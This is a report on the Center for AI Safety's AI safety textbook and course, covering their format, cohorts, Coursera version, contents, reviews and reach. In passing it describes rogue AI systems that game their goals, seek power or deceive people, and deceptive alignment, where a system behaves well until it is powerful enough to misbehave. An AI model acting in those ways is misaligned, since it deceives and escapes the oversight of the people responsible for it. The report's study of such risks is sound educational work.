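# The AI Safety, Ethics and Society Textbook and Course: Reach and Reception

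## What are the textbook and the course?

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks, is a textbook about the harm that advanced AI systems could do to society and how people might prevent it. It assumes no technical training and is free to read online. In a free course based on the book, small groups work through the material over about three months. The book and the course share a name, which this report abbreviates to AISES.

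Both come from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does AI safety research and field-building (bringing people, skills and resources into a research field). Many people know CAIS for its short public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Hendrycks directs CAIS and has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. Edson's (2025) recruiting email for the course, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, also introduced him as the creator of MMLU, a widely used test of language models, and as an adviser to xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded, and Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The advisory roles are relevant because competition between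 AI developers is one of the book's main subjects and xAI is one of the competitors.

### Why CAIS wanted a new textbook

The Center for AI Safety's post *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* launched the book and course in spring 2024 and explains the reasoning behind them, drawing partly on the book's preface. Making AI safe is more than a machine learning problem. Engineers might make a single model quite reliable, and things could still go badly if rival companies cut corners to stay ahead or an organisation puts profit before safety. To think about these problems, a reader needs some engineering, some economics and several other subjects, "which have so far not been combined in a single text".

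Courses and reading lists on AI safety already existed by 2024, including a course by CAIS itself. CAIS thought the field lacked a single book that a newcomer from any discipline could read from the beginning.

The book's eight chapters run from catastrophic risks and the basics of machine learning to ethics, game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and governance. Much of the book teaches general frameworks, such as game theory, complex systems and international relations, and applies them to individuals, companies, states and AI systems. CAIS chose this approach because AI changes quickly, and it hoped that readers with general tools would cope better when the risks changed. As a result, some parts of the book have little to do with AI directly.

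### The earlier course, Intro to ML Safety

In 2022 CAIS had released a much more technical course, Intro to ML Safety, which Hendrycks also designed and taught. It was for people who already knew deep learning, the machine learning (ML) method of training large neural networks that underlies current AI. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, the listing for the run from 20 February to 21 April 2023, describes eight weeks of readings and lecture videos, with compulsory homework and coding tasks. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, the call for applications, recommended the course to people with a machine learning background who wanted careers in empirical safety research.

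Its technical core had four parts:

- **Robustness:** getting models to behave acceptably when they meet unusual or hostile inputs.
- **Monitoring:** spotting hazards early, including hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model.
- **Alignment:** reducing the danger that a model pursues the wrong goals.
- **Systemic safety:** using AI to make the rest of society better at handling AI, for example by improving how institutions make decisions.

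Students did programming exercises on some of these, such as writing methods to defend a model against adversarial attacks.

The textbook has the same four headings as sections of a single chapter, "Single Agent Safety", according to the full table of contents on CAIS's *Featured Projects* page. So material that made up the core of an eight-week course now takes up about one chapter in eight. The old course's unit on analysing hazards also has a successor, in the chapter on safety engineering. Ethics, game theory and governance, which had at most a small place in Intro to ML Safety, fill the book's last three chapters.

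Intro to ML Safety also assumed knowledge of deep learning, whereas AISES explains it in a chapter without mathematics. Students who finished the older course would have written code to work on real safety problems. AISES can be completed without writing any, but it covers many more of the reasons why a technical fix might not be enough. That seems a sensible trade for future policy staff, but a worse one for people who want to do empirical research.

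### Publication and cohorts

CAIS put the whole text online in spring 2024 and opened applications for the first course at the same time, with a deadline of 31 May. Taylor & Francis published the print edition in December 2024, along with a free open-access edition. The first participants therefore used the web version and finished the course before the printed book came out. An audiobook is also available on Spotify.

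CAIS runs the course in cohorts, groups of people who take it over the same dates. Four of them have known dates:

- **July to October 2024.** CAIS planned this one as nine weeks of discussion and four weeks of project work.
- **February to May 2025.** CAIS calls this the spring 2025 cohort.
- **23 June to 14 September 2025.** Applications closed on 30 May.
- **3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026.** Applications closed on 10 October. Edson (2025) advertised this cohort in a second email, under the same title as the first.

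Other groups can also use the material to teach students outside CAIS's own cohorts, and at least one planned to. AISIG's *Introducing a brand-new course* announced a local run for students in Groningen, in the Netherlands, during the 2024–25 academic year. For the previous two years, AISIG had taught an older curriculum, AI Safety Fundamentals, to more than 40 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. It moved to AISES because it wanted to cover malicious use, accidents during development, and "enfeeblement" as well as the problem of controlling AI systems. Enfeeblement is the worry that people come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer manage without it.

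### Taking the course

Participants apply through an online form, and the timetable can be tight. For both cohorts that Edson advertised, applications closed 24 days before the start, and the email about the November cohort went out on 3 October, a week before the deadline. The course is free and entirely online. CAIS estimates the workload at about five hours a week, which it considers manageable alongside a job or a degree.

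In the format CAIS set out in 2024, participants spend the first nine weeks on the book. They do the readings, watch lecture videos and join discussions in small groups, each led by a facilitator. None of this requires programming.

Participants spend the last four weeks on a personal project. CAIS described it as a way to extend what they have learned and to help with their next steps, and gave a brief research exercise as an example. If the project also takes five hours a week, the whole course takes about 65 hours, including 20 for the project. That is enough for a short paper or a small experiment, but hardly enough for a finished piece of research.

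The projects that CAIS picked out as the best of two 2025 cohorts vary a great deal. In spring, Joseph Chiarenzelli wrote on how to empower insiders to ensure AI safety, Alexander Golubski on whether China will centralise its computing power by 2030, and Devina Jain on a rubric for judging how far to trust the benchmarks that people use to test language models. Both of the summer winners were technical. Marshall Jiang studied how a mathematical optimisation method called Gauss-Newton fares under adversarial attack, and Sachit Malik proposed a way to detect attackers who hijack systems made up of several AI agents. Honourable mentions went to David Rischel, for an essay on whether AI systems reason, and to Nate Sharpe, for a project with the title "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work.)

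CAIS chose these projects as the best, so they are a poor guide to the typical project. They suggest that some participants arrived with considerable technical skill, which the course does not require. Someone who knew only the book's non-mathematical account of machine learning would struggle to produce a study of Gauss-Newton methods within a few weeks.

In both emails, Edson promised participants a certificate "upon completion" of the course, but did not say what they have to do to complete it.

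The course format has changed little. The workload, price and online setting were the same in late 2025 as in the first announcement. The 2024 plan was for 13 weeks, while the summer 2025 dates span exactly 12, which leaves eight weeks for the book if the project still took four. The next cohort's dates span 13 weeks again, but they include Christmas and New Year, so the extra week may have been a holiday. The certificate may be an addition, as the 2024 launch post does not mention one.

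The clearest difference is in how CAIS recruited participants. The launch post invited students and professionals in general, particularly those wondering how to contribute through research or other careers. The 2025 emails went to the European Political Science Association's mailing list. Edson told its members that economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between states, and that specialists in politics and international relations were well placed to help. This fits the book's argument that AI safety needs people from outside computer science. But CAIS may still have been recruiting elsewhere, since emails to one professional list would naturally address that profession.

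### The Coursera version

On 13 October 2026 Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, announced a free course called "Introduction to AI Safety" on Coursera, a commercial platform where people generally study at their own pace. Hendrycks describes it on the book's website as an "abridged and updated version" of the textbook. It has three modules:

1. What AI can do today, and what drives its progress.
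2. The major risks from AI. CAIS gives malicious use, competitive pressures and loss of control as examples.
3. Strategies for governing AI, at different scales.

The course appears to be heavily abridged from the textbook. Judging by these short descriptions, no module is devoted to ethics, complex systems or safety engineering, though each has a chapter in the book. The textbook also sorts catastrophic risks into four kinds, and CAIS's examples for the second module omit one of them, the risk from badly run organisations. The course may well cover it anyway, since the module's summary is only one sentence long.

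The updating matters most for the first module, because the textbook's description of what AI systems can do was written in 2024 and goes out of date faster than the rest of the book. Game theory, by contrast, has changed little since then. The Coursera course is probably the better place to start for a current picture of AI and its risks, though readers who want the frameworks will still need the book.

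Coursera learners seem to study alone, unlike those who join a cohort. CAIS mentions no discussion groups, facilitators or four-week project in its descriptions of the new course. But Coursera learners don't have to wait for a cohort to open or risk being turned down.

### Does the cohort course still run?

CAIS is probably not running a cohort of the course at the moment. The latest cohort with known dates ended on 1 February 2026, and CAIS does not appear to have advertised any starting in 2026. In May 2026 the book's website still had a menu link to join the course. By 22 November its home page had no cohort dates or call for applications, and pointed visitors to Coursera.

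There is some evidence that AISES had not closed. In mid-November 2026, CAIS still listed it on its home page next to the Coursera course, with a link to learn more and no notice of closure. But organisations often leave old programmes on their home pages, and this page still gave 24 March, months earlier, as the application deadline for a different CAIS fellowship.

In an undated comment on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54* (May 2025), a reader asked when the course would reopen, because the application page read "closed". This is weak evidence that the course had ended, since applications close before every cohort and at least one more cohort ran after the newsletter came out.

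Most likely, CAIS has paused the cohorts and now sends newcomers to Coursera. It is unclear whether CAIS plans to resume the cohorts.

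## How broadly does the textbook frame AI risk, and what do reviewers say?

The textbook is about societal-scale risk, CAIS's term for harm from AI that would affect society as a whole, up to catastrophe. It covers much more than how to control an AI system, and a good deal of it concerns companies, armies and governments. The only known independent reviews are a few reader comments on Goodreads, which are mostly favourable.

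### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks opens with four ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Four later chapters each address one of them, though he admits that the match is loose because many of the ideas apply to more than one risk.

| Source of risk | Examples in the first chapter | Chapter that takes it further | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Bioterrorism, AI agents that someone deliberately sets loose, concentration of power | Governance | 49 |
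| AI race | Military arms races, competition between companies | Collective Action Problems | 84 |
| Organisational risks | Accidents, poor safety practices | Safety Engineering | 62 |
| Rogue AIs | Systems that game their goals, seek power or deceive people | Single-Agent Safety | 61 |

A rogue AI is a system that escapes human control and pursues its own goals. A collective action problem is a situation in which the parties' individually sensible choices leave them all worse off. The remaining chapters give an overview of the risks, introduce machine learning, and cover complex systems and ethics.

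The four risks can also make each other worse. Armies that fear falling behind might hand more weapons to AI systems, and a rogue AI would be far more dangerous if it controlled those weapons. Hendrycks suggests that limiting autonomous weapons might therefore do more good than adding safeguards against loss of control. Someone who thought only about the AI system could easily miss that option.

The three parts of Hendrycks's book total 494 pages by the publisher's count. The "Ethics and Society" part has 214 pages (43%), and the chapter on single-agent safety, which includes the section on alignment, has 61 (12%). The longest chapter is "Collective Action Problems".

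### Why borrow from other fields?

Hendrycks thinks most people reason about AI risk with models they have never spelled out. He wants to replace these with explicit models that have proven useful in other fields. He also expects such general frameworks to outlast today's AI systems.

This is convincing for game theory, but other long-established frameworks can fit poorly. The safety engineering chapter teaches several classic ways to analyse accidents, including the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Hendrycks then reports that safety engineers largely consider these methods too simple and outdated. The methods trace accidents to a failed part, but some accidents happen without one. In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component worked as designed. Its sensors registered the unfolding of the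 legs as a landing, so the software switched off the thrusters too early. The chapter then covers newer models that treat the people, the technology and the organisation as one system.

### Nines of reliability

One of the simplest tools in the chapter is a way of measuring a system's reliability, meaning the chance that it gets any given decision right. Percentages close to 100% are misleading because they make large differences in error rates look small. A system that is 99% reliable makes a hundred times as many mistakes as one that is 99.99% reliable.

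Engineers get round this by counting the nines. A system with 90% reliability has one nine, and a system with 99% has two. If p is the reliability as a decimal, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Each extra nine cuts the number of mistakes to a tenth. Hendrycks illustrates this with self-driving cars:

| Reliability | Nines | Expect a mistake about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 2 decisions |
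| 90% | 1 | 10 decisions |
| 99% | 2 | 100 decisions |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 decisions |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 decisions |

If a journey takes 1,000 decisions and mistakes are independent, a car that gets 99.9% of decisions right (three nines) would complete only about 37% of its journeys without a mistake. At 99.99% (four nines), it would complete about 90%.

Hendrycks also uses nines to estimate how effective safeguards are. He imagines an AI system with three of them: training to refuse harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" that steers it away from actions that lower human wellbeing, and watchdog programs that look for misbehaviour. Each stops 90% of the harm that reaches it. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first safeguard stops 900, the second 90 and the third nine. One gets through, so together the safeguards provide three nines.

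That sum is correct only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. If the harmful actions that get past the first safeguard also tend to get past the other two, so that each of those stops only half of what reaches it, 25 harmful actions get through and the system has 1.6 nines. Hendrycks thinks it is reasonable in many cases to count each new layer as a full nine. That seems optimistic for AI, where the safeguards may themselves be AI models with similar weaknesses.

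Hendrycks warns that nines also don't measure how bad a mistake would be. A chess program and a car might both have three nines of reliability, but only the car's mistakes are likely to kill someone. If a single failure would permanently destroy civilisation, one more nine would make civilisation's expected lifespan ten times as long.

### An AI race as a prisoner's dilemma

The book's account of AI races starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Hendrycks presents the usual version, in which two burglary suspects must each decide whether to betray the other, and then describes the AI race in words. The same numbers work for two imaginary AI developers, A and B, who can each take care over safety or rush a product out. A's score comes first in each cell, and more negative scores are worse.

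| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **A rushes** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

A does better by rushing whether B takes care (0 rather than −1) or rushes (−3 rather than −8). The same reasoning applies to B, so both rush and end up with −3, although they could both have had −1 by taking care. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

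One remedy is to change the scores. Hendrycks adds a penalty of three for betrayal, as a criminal gang might do to members who talk to the police. For the developers, the penalty could be a fine for careless releases. A developer that rushes while its rival takes care now gets −3, worse than the −1 it would get by also taking care. Mutual care is therefore stable, but so is mutual rushing, because a developer that expects its rival to rush gets −6 by rushing and −8 by taking care. With these numbers, taking care would be the better choice in every case only if the fine exceeded five.

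Real developers interact repeatedly, so they can reward care and punish carelessness. This can sustain cooperation, but only if they don't know which round will be the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Hendrycks doesn't expect repetition to be enough, and gives the release of chatbots as an example. Some companies held back their chatbots over safety concerns, others released first and won attention and investment, and the cautious companies then hurried to catch up.

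For companies, he uses a second model in which rivals bid for a prize with the risk of catastrophe they are willing to accept. The company that accepts the most risk wins, unless the catastrophe happens. In this model, two evenly matched companies push the risk up to 33%. That figure follows if, for example, each has an even chance of winning and would lose as much in a catastrophe as the prize is worth. At a risk of one third, each company has a one-third chance of the prize and a one-third chance of an equal loss, so it expects to break even, and at any higher risk it would expect to lose by entering the race.

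Hendrycks calls this a "toy model", and it is hard to take 33% as a forecast. He also compares an AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In Chicken, a driver who is sure that the other won't swerve should swerve, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a developer should rush whatever its rivals do. Readers get several ways to think about an AI race but little help in deciding which one fits real companies.

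### Endorsements and reader reviews

Three academics praise the book in its opening pages. Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher and Turing Award winner, calls it an "important resource". David Krueger of Cambridge calls it a "must-read". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, recommends it "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments". CAIS uses these endorsements in its publicity. *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a CAIS programme manager's message to a mailing list, cited Bengio and Barak. The only reply came from Nathan Lambert, who recommended his own free book.

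The endorsements are some evidence in the book's favor, since they come from serious researchers. But authors and publishers choose which endorsements to print, so readers can't learn about the book's weaknesses from them.

Hendrycks's book has 25 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.8 out of 5. Eighteen readers gave it four or five stars, six gave it three and one gave it two. It has seven written reviews, the latest from December 2025. In April 2025, one reader called it a good reference book and liked that it brings together the knowledge of many experts.

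Rhea was the least impressed reviewer, having seen most of the arguments before, and came away closer to being an AI safety sceptic, but didn't say which arguments had that effect. Rhea had picked up the book to pass the time during a friend's video call and admitted to a possible bias against Hendrycks. Rhea still saw some value in having everything in one place for newcomers, which is largely the book's purpose.

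Academic journals may also have reviewed the book, but such reviews are hard to find, as are reviews on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Call for suggestions* (2025), Barak asked LessWrong users what to teach in a graduate course on AI safety. They recommended dozens of papers, as well as courses at Princeton, Stanford and Toronto, but nobody mentioned the textbook, which had been online for a year. This may have little to do with its quality, because Barak wanted a course that was 80% technical and said he could never teach from other people's material.

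### Is it too thin on alignment and solutions?

Rose Seidl, another Goodreads reviewer of Hendrycks's book, thought its ideas were very important but "extremely high-level". Seidl found the book a good introduction to the risks but thought it gave little sense of what to do about them.

This seems fair on the technical side. The section on alignment runs from page 150 to page 169, about 4% of Hendrycks's book. In it, Hendrycks spends about two pages on techniques to control AI systems and about two on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. By comparison, he spends more than two pages on whether AI systems might extort each other by threatening to torture simulated minds.

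These figures slightly understate the coverage, because the book discusses some closely related problems elsewhere, such as AI systems that exploit badly specified goals. The ethics chapter also discusses which values an AI system should have. Readers who want to do alignment research will still need other books.

Good alternatives to the textbook may be hard to find. In the discussion under *Call for suggestions*, one commenter complained that there were still no good resources that clearly explained what the hard part of alignment is, let alone how to do research on it. The commenter may not have known about the textbook, but its few pages on the subject probably wouldn't have changed their mind.

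Barak has defended the same trade-off in his own teaching. In *learnings from ai safety course so far*, he compared his broad Harvard course to a "tasting menu" that couldn't go deep into any topic, and said he wasn't sure he wanted to change this.

Seidl's complaint is weaker on policy. The governance chapter discusses options including safety standards, legal liability, international agreements and control over computing power, though these are mainly for governments and companies to carry out. For readers who want to help, Hendrycks refers to the book's website, which has "some brief suggestions".

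Seidl also noticed many typos in the online version, and the published edition has some too. The caption to the table on reliability reads "nine or reliability", and a sentence about cooperative strategies gives "7.6" as an example, apparently a figure number where a name should be.

Andre, another Goodreads reviewer, would have given the book five stars if it were shorter, and blamed its length on the material on traditional cyber security and fault tolerance. The criticism is fair for fault tolerance, since the safety engineering chapter is a page longer than the one on single-agent safety, but cyber security takes up very little of the book. Other readers may enjoy the engineering. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review of CAIS's earlier course, an engineer from the oil and gas industry found the course's use of safety engineering especially valuable.

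### Does it neglect present harms?

Hendrycks deliberately leaves out many of the harms AI already causes. In the preface he says that other authors have covered these harms well, including misinformation, breaches of privacy and environmental damage, and that he will focus on new, large-scale threats from advanced systems.

No AI ethics scholar seems to have reviewed the book, but two philosophers have criticised this way of dividing up the subject. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They object to definitions that centre on future catastrophes, and cite as one example an earlier paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, which emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks". The boundaries of a field affect which research gets priority and which experts politicians listen to. If people who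 work on bias or privacy fall outside AI safety, harms they could have prevented may occur.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss the textbook, and their criticism only partly applies to it. Hendrycks devotes about eleven pages to fairness and bias, and has shorter sections on inequality, persuasive AI and the concentration of power. Privacy and environmental damage don't have their own sections. He doesn't deny that these harms matter or that they belong to AI safety. But a newcomer who reads only the textbook could easily conclude that AI safety is mostly about catastrophes, the impression Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to correct.

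They also oppose the idea that research must use the methods of safety engineering to count as AI safety. The textbook does not imply this, since well over 100 of its pages cover ethics and governance.

### Are contested views presented as settled?

None of the Goodreads reviewers makes this complaint, and the textbook is uneven on the point. Hendrycks acknowledges disagreement in ethics. He sets out three rival theories of wellbeing and suggests that an AI system might use a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral theories negotiate and vote, so that no single theory decides everything.

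Hendrycks is less careful about AI races. In his account of the race, he presents the companies that were first to release their chatbots simply as the ones that stopped cooperating. He doesn't consider the argument that early releases did good by letting the public and outside researchers see the problems while the systems were still fairly weak. An instructor could usefully assign that passage for discussion alongside an argument for early release.

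### What has dated?

The reader who praised the book in April 2025 also predicted that it would need updating. Hendrycks posted the latest version of the preprint on 15 November 2024, so it covers no later AI systems or laws. The chapters most likely to become outdated are those on governance and the introduction to AI, which together make up 23% of the book. Teachers who use the book today should add recent reading on both.

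## How many people have they reached, and with what results?

CAIS reported 240 participants in the first cohort, in 2024, and now advertises a figure of more than 1,000 without explaining it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the book's readers or of people taking the Coursera version. Evidence about results is even more limited, and consists mainly of eight student projects that CAIS chose to feature, a few favourable remarks from participants and a recommendation from a well-known blogger.

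### The two published figures

The figure of 240 first appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a December newsletter reviewing the year. A month later, CAIS said in *AI Safety Newsletter #46* (2025) that all 240 belonged to the 2024 session. It didn't say whether 240 people had been admitted or had attended.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described AISES on its home page with the words "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". This larger figure could be a count of everyone who has taken part or a statement of what CAIS hopes to achieve. It can't include Coursera learners, because the same line was on the page in June, four months before CAIS announced the Coursera course.

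In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's website menu listed impact reports only for 2023 and 2024, but three of the four known cohorts began in 2025. A more recent annual report might have shown how many people the course reached and with what results.

If the 1,000 are all participants, they include the first 240, and CAIS ran only the four known cohorts, then about 760 people joined the other three cohorts in 2025, or roughly 250 per cohort. That is close to the size of the first cohort, so 1,000 is believable as a count of participants.

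Any of those assumptions could be wrong. CAIS may have included people who took Intro to ML Safety, or students who used the material in local groups, in which case its own cohorts were smaller. The plus sign also means the total could be larger. Still, the figure seems most likely to be a rounded count of participants.

### How many people finish?

CAIS has not published the number of applicants, the acceptance rate or the completion rate. It must have some idea of the completion rate, since it promised certificates to 2025 participants who finished the course.

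In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that 50% of participants in a course by BlueDot Impact, another AI safety course provider, completed a project, up from 36% in the previous run. At those rates, between 86 and 120 of CAIS's first 240 participants would have completed one. AIS Collab Germany, which runs AI safety discussion groups for students and professionals, found that around half of its participants stayed engaged throughout.

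These courses differ from AISES, so CAIS's completion rate might be much higher or lower. But the "1000+" figure does not show that a thousand people have worked through the whole course.

CAIS publishes fuller figures for some of its other work. In the 2024 review, it reported that its compute cluster, which gives safety researchers access to computing power, had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, with more than 4,000 citations in total. For the course, it gave only the number of participants. This may be partly because papers and citations are much easier to count than what someone has learned.

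### Readers, downloads and Coursera learners

The book has probably had many more readers than the course has had participants, since anyone can open the website without applying, but the numbers to confirm this are missing.

| Measure | Figure from CAIS | What each one would represent |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort participants | 240 in 2024 | A person who joined the course and may not have finished it |
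| "Future AI safety leaders" | 1000+ | Unclear |
| Coursera enrolments | None | A person who signed up and may not have started |
| Downloads of the book | None | A copy of a file that someone may never have opened |
| Readers of the online text | None | Anything from one visit to the whole book |

Adding up all of these figures would be misleading. A participant in the spring 2025 cohort who also read chapters on the website, downloaded the PDF and enrolled on Coursera a year later would be counted four times. An instructor who downloaded the PDF once and shared it with 30 students would add only one download to the total.

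The amount people learn also varies widely. Someone who completes the 12-week cohort course spends about 60 hours on it, while enrolling on Coursera may take less than a minute. The number of people who finished the last module would be more useful than a large enrolment figure, which would mainly show that the course was easy to find.

The intended audience for Hendrycks's book includes upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates on courses about AI safety, ethics and policy. A few large university classes could easily outnumber all four cohorts, but there is little evidence of how many instructors assign the book. AI safety groups provide some evidence of use. AISIG planned to teach the course in Groningen, and BAISC includes the textbook in a list of structured ways to learn about AI's risks and capabilities, though this doesn't show that anyone has read it.

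### Whom CAIS recruited

In the January issue of its newsletter, CAIS invited subscribers to apply for the spring cohort. The newsletter had more than 24,000 subscribers by December 2024, three times as many as at the start of that year. CAIS wrote in the invitation issue that the course brought together "exceptional participants from diverse disciplines and countries". That suggests some selection, but CAIS gave no breakdown by country or profession.

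CAIS used the European Political Science Association's mailing list twice in 2025 to reach people who, unlike newsletter subscribers, might not already be interested in AI safety. Edson described the course to them as a way to help "more experts in relevant fields" apply their skills to AI safety. So CAIS was looking for established experts as well as students choosing a career.

It is unclear how many political scientists joined. The summer 2025 cohort was the first that Edson advertised to the association. None of the three projects that the Center for AI Safety featured from that cohort was about politics, whereas several from the spring cohort were, but with so few projects this may well be chance.

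The course also got free publicity from Scott Alexander, whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, is popular with people interested in AI safety. In his 2024 notice for the first cohort, which is preserved on the *Center for AI Safety* page of an archive of the blog, he warned readers not to be fooled by the words "virtual course", because this one had group sessions and graded projects.

### Alexander's recommendation

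Alexander mentioned the course again in January 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 366*, this time recommending it on the grounds of having seen "a decent number of people" get involved in the field after starting with courses like these. In Alexander's view, such courses don't fully prepare anyone, but they teach people enough about the field to know where to go next. Alexander also quoted CAIS's promise to help participants identify next steps, such as further research or a relevant job.

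Alexander follows the field closely, and this is a plausible account of what an introductory course can do, but it describes a whole type of course rather than AISES specifically. Only one AISES cohort had finished by then, about three months earlier, so most of the people Alexander had in mind must have started elsewhere. Alexander added that readers "could also just download the textbook", but didn't discuss what the group sessions would add.

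### What the featured projects achieved

CAIS has featured eight projects from the spring and summer 2025 cohorts, five as the best and three as honourable mentions. If each cohort had about 250 people, the eight projects represent fewer than 2% of participants. Two of the spring projects show what able participants can do in four weeks.

*From Scores to Trust* (Jain, 2025) presents a rubric that scores language-model benchmarks from 0 to 3 on each of ten criteria, such as whether a benchmark covers its subject well and whether small changes of wording alter the results. Jain based the rubric on earlier work as an engineer at Cruise, a self-driving car company, designing a checklist for deciding whether simulated driving predicted safety on real roads.

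Jain tested an automated version on 300 questions from MMLU, the test Hendrycks created, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Rewording the questions and making similar changes lowered the model's score by at most two percentage points, which is a good sign. But about 80% of the questions were too easy to distinguish between strong models.

Jain also found that the model's score had a confidence interval (the range of scores that chance could plausibly explain) 7.5 points wide. Jain concluded that a rise from 87% to 90% might be pure noise. For a score of 87% on n questions, the width of the usual 95% interval is roughly

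2 × 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / n)

With 300 questions this comes to 7.6 points, almost exactly what Jain found. The problem is mostly the small sample, which was about 2% of MMLU. With all of the roughly 15,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about 1.1 points, and a rise of three points would probably be real. Jain called the findings "directional signals, not final verdicts" and acknowledged that the full benchmark would give a tighter estimate.

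This is impressive for a few weeks of part-time work, though it is less clear how much credit the course deserves. Jain listed the course's group discussions, weeks of reading and some experiments among the things that shaped the rubric, but had brought the central idea from an earlier job.

Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which received an honourable mention, shows the course's influence more clearly. Sharpe wrote it after the 12-week course and organised the dangers under the textbook's four sources of risk. Sharpe argues that people could choose not to build AGI until they are much more confident that it is safe, and cites earlier cases of restraint, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning.

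Sharpe admits that this argument has weaknesses, since AGI offers far greater economic and military rewards than most of the technologies that countries have given up, and compliance would be harder to check. Sharpe favours building systems that have at most two of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is intelligent without being general or autonomous. Sharpe doesn't call for an immediate pause on all frontier AI development.

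During a final review, however, Sharpe found "a whole slew of posts" from several years earlier that made many of the same points. An experienced researcher would normally look for earlier work before writing. Perhaps nobody in the course pointed the posts out, or four weeks left too little time to search. The essay shows that a participant could use the course's ideas to build a coherent argument, but it is weaker evidence that the course prepares people to contribute new ideas to the field.

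People outside the course also read the essay. One commenter, who had followed Sharpe's link from Astral Codex Ten, praised it and asked what someone who didn't work in AI or have much influence on policy could usefully do. Seidl raised much the same problem with the textbook.

### What participants say about the teaching

Participants have published very little about the teaching itself, and detailed accounts of the facilitators, the pace or the feedback on projects are hard to find. One commenter on CAIS's review of 2024 was "very grateful" for the course and said it had improved their understanding of the field. Jain also mentions the group discussions favourably but doesn't describe what happened in them.

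The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the course is good. People who leave a free course after two weeks rarely write about it, and those who comment on CAIS's newsletter probably like CAIS already. Participants whose projects CAIS singled out also have more reason than most to be pleased.

### Did it change what people know or do?

There is no public evidence that would answer this. CAIS has not published tests of what participants knew before and after the course, or figures on how many later worked in AI safety.

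Surveys provide a little evidence of results. AIS Collab Germany reported that about a quarter of its participants indicated plans for a long-term career in AI safety. But people often don't carry out such plans, and many of these participants may have had them before they joined. Any list of successful AISES graduates would have the same problem, because an engineer who already works on safety and spends five hours a week studying AI risk may well have moved into AI safety without the course.

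CAIS could get a better estimate by comparing participants with applicants it narrowly turned down, if there were enough of them. Otherwise, it could ask the 2024 participants what they have done in the two years since they finished the course, which is long enough for some to have changed jobs or published research.

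## How does the course compare with BlueDot Impact's courses?

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety and biosecurity, is a much larger course provider than CAIS. Its introductory course, AGI Strategy, takes less than half as long as AISES and focuses more on getting people into the field. BlueDot has published far more about its results, though the best figures are for older courses.

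### How BlueDot's courses developed

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. The people who had run an early course called AGI Safety Fundamentals founded BlueDot Impact the following year to focus on courses. Under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, they taught one course on alignment and later another on governance. The governance curriculum, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*, began with machine learning, moved through regulation and international agreements, and ended with career advice and then a project.

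These older courses were very similar to AISES. Around the start of 2024, BlueDot Impact described all its courses as part-time, taking about five hours a week for two to three months. That summer, its alignment course and the first AISES cohort ran at nearly the same time, and both ended with a project of about 20 hours.

BlueDot has since made its courses shorter and more specialised. In November 2026 BlueDot Impact listed four on its home page, each lasting 25 to 40 hours:

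- AGI Strategy, an introduction to where AI is heading and what could make it go well.
- Technical AI Safety, for people who want to align or control AI models.
- Frontier AI Governance, on the role of governments.
- Biosecurity, on defence against biological threats that AI makes worse.

Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course and then specialise. BlueDot strongly recommends, but doesn't require, taking it before *Technical AI Safety*. Complete beginners can take a free 90-minute course first.

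### The two courses side by side

BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course is the closest equivalent to AISES. Its details below come mainly from the *AGI Strategy* course page as of December 2026, and the number of participants comes from BlueDot's *About us* page. The AISES column describes the course as CAIS last ran it.

| | AISES | AGI Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Students and professionals from any field | Experts who want to redirect their skills, people heading for AI safety jobs, committed newcomers |
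| Length | 12–13 weeks at about 5 hours a week | 5 weeks at 5 hours a week, or 5 days at 5 hours a day |
| Cost | Free | Free |
| Selection | By application, with no published acceptance rate | By application, with a rejection rate above 50% |
| Reading | One textbook | Articles and reports by many authors |
| Topics | Risks, machine learning, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, game theory, governance | The race to AGI, AI progress, routes to harm, strategies, ways to contribute |
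| Project | Four weeks | A personal action plan |
| Participants per year | 240 in 2024 | 3,500 in 2024, across all BlueDot courses |
| Published evaluation | Participant numbers and selected projects | Attendance, projects and careers, for older courses |
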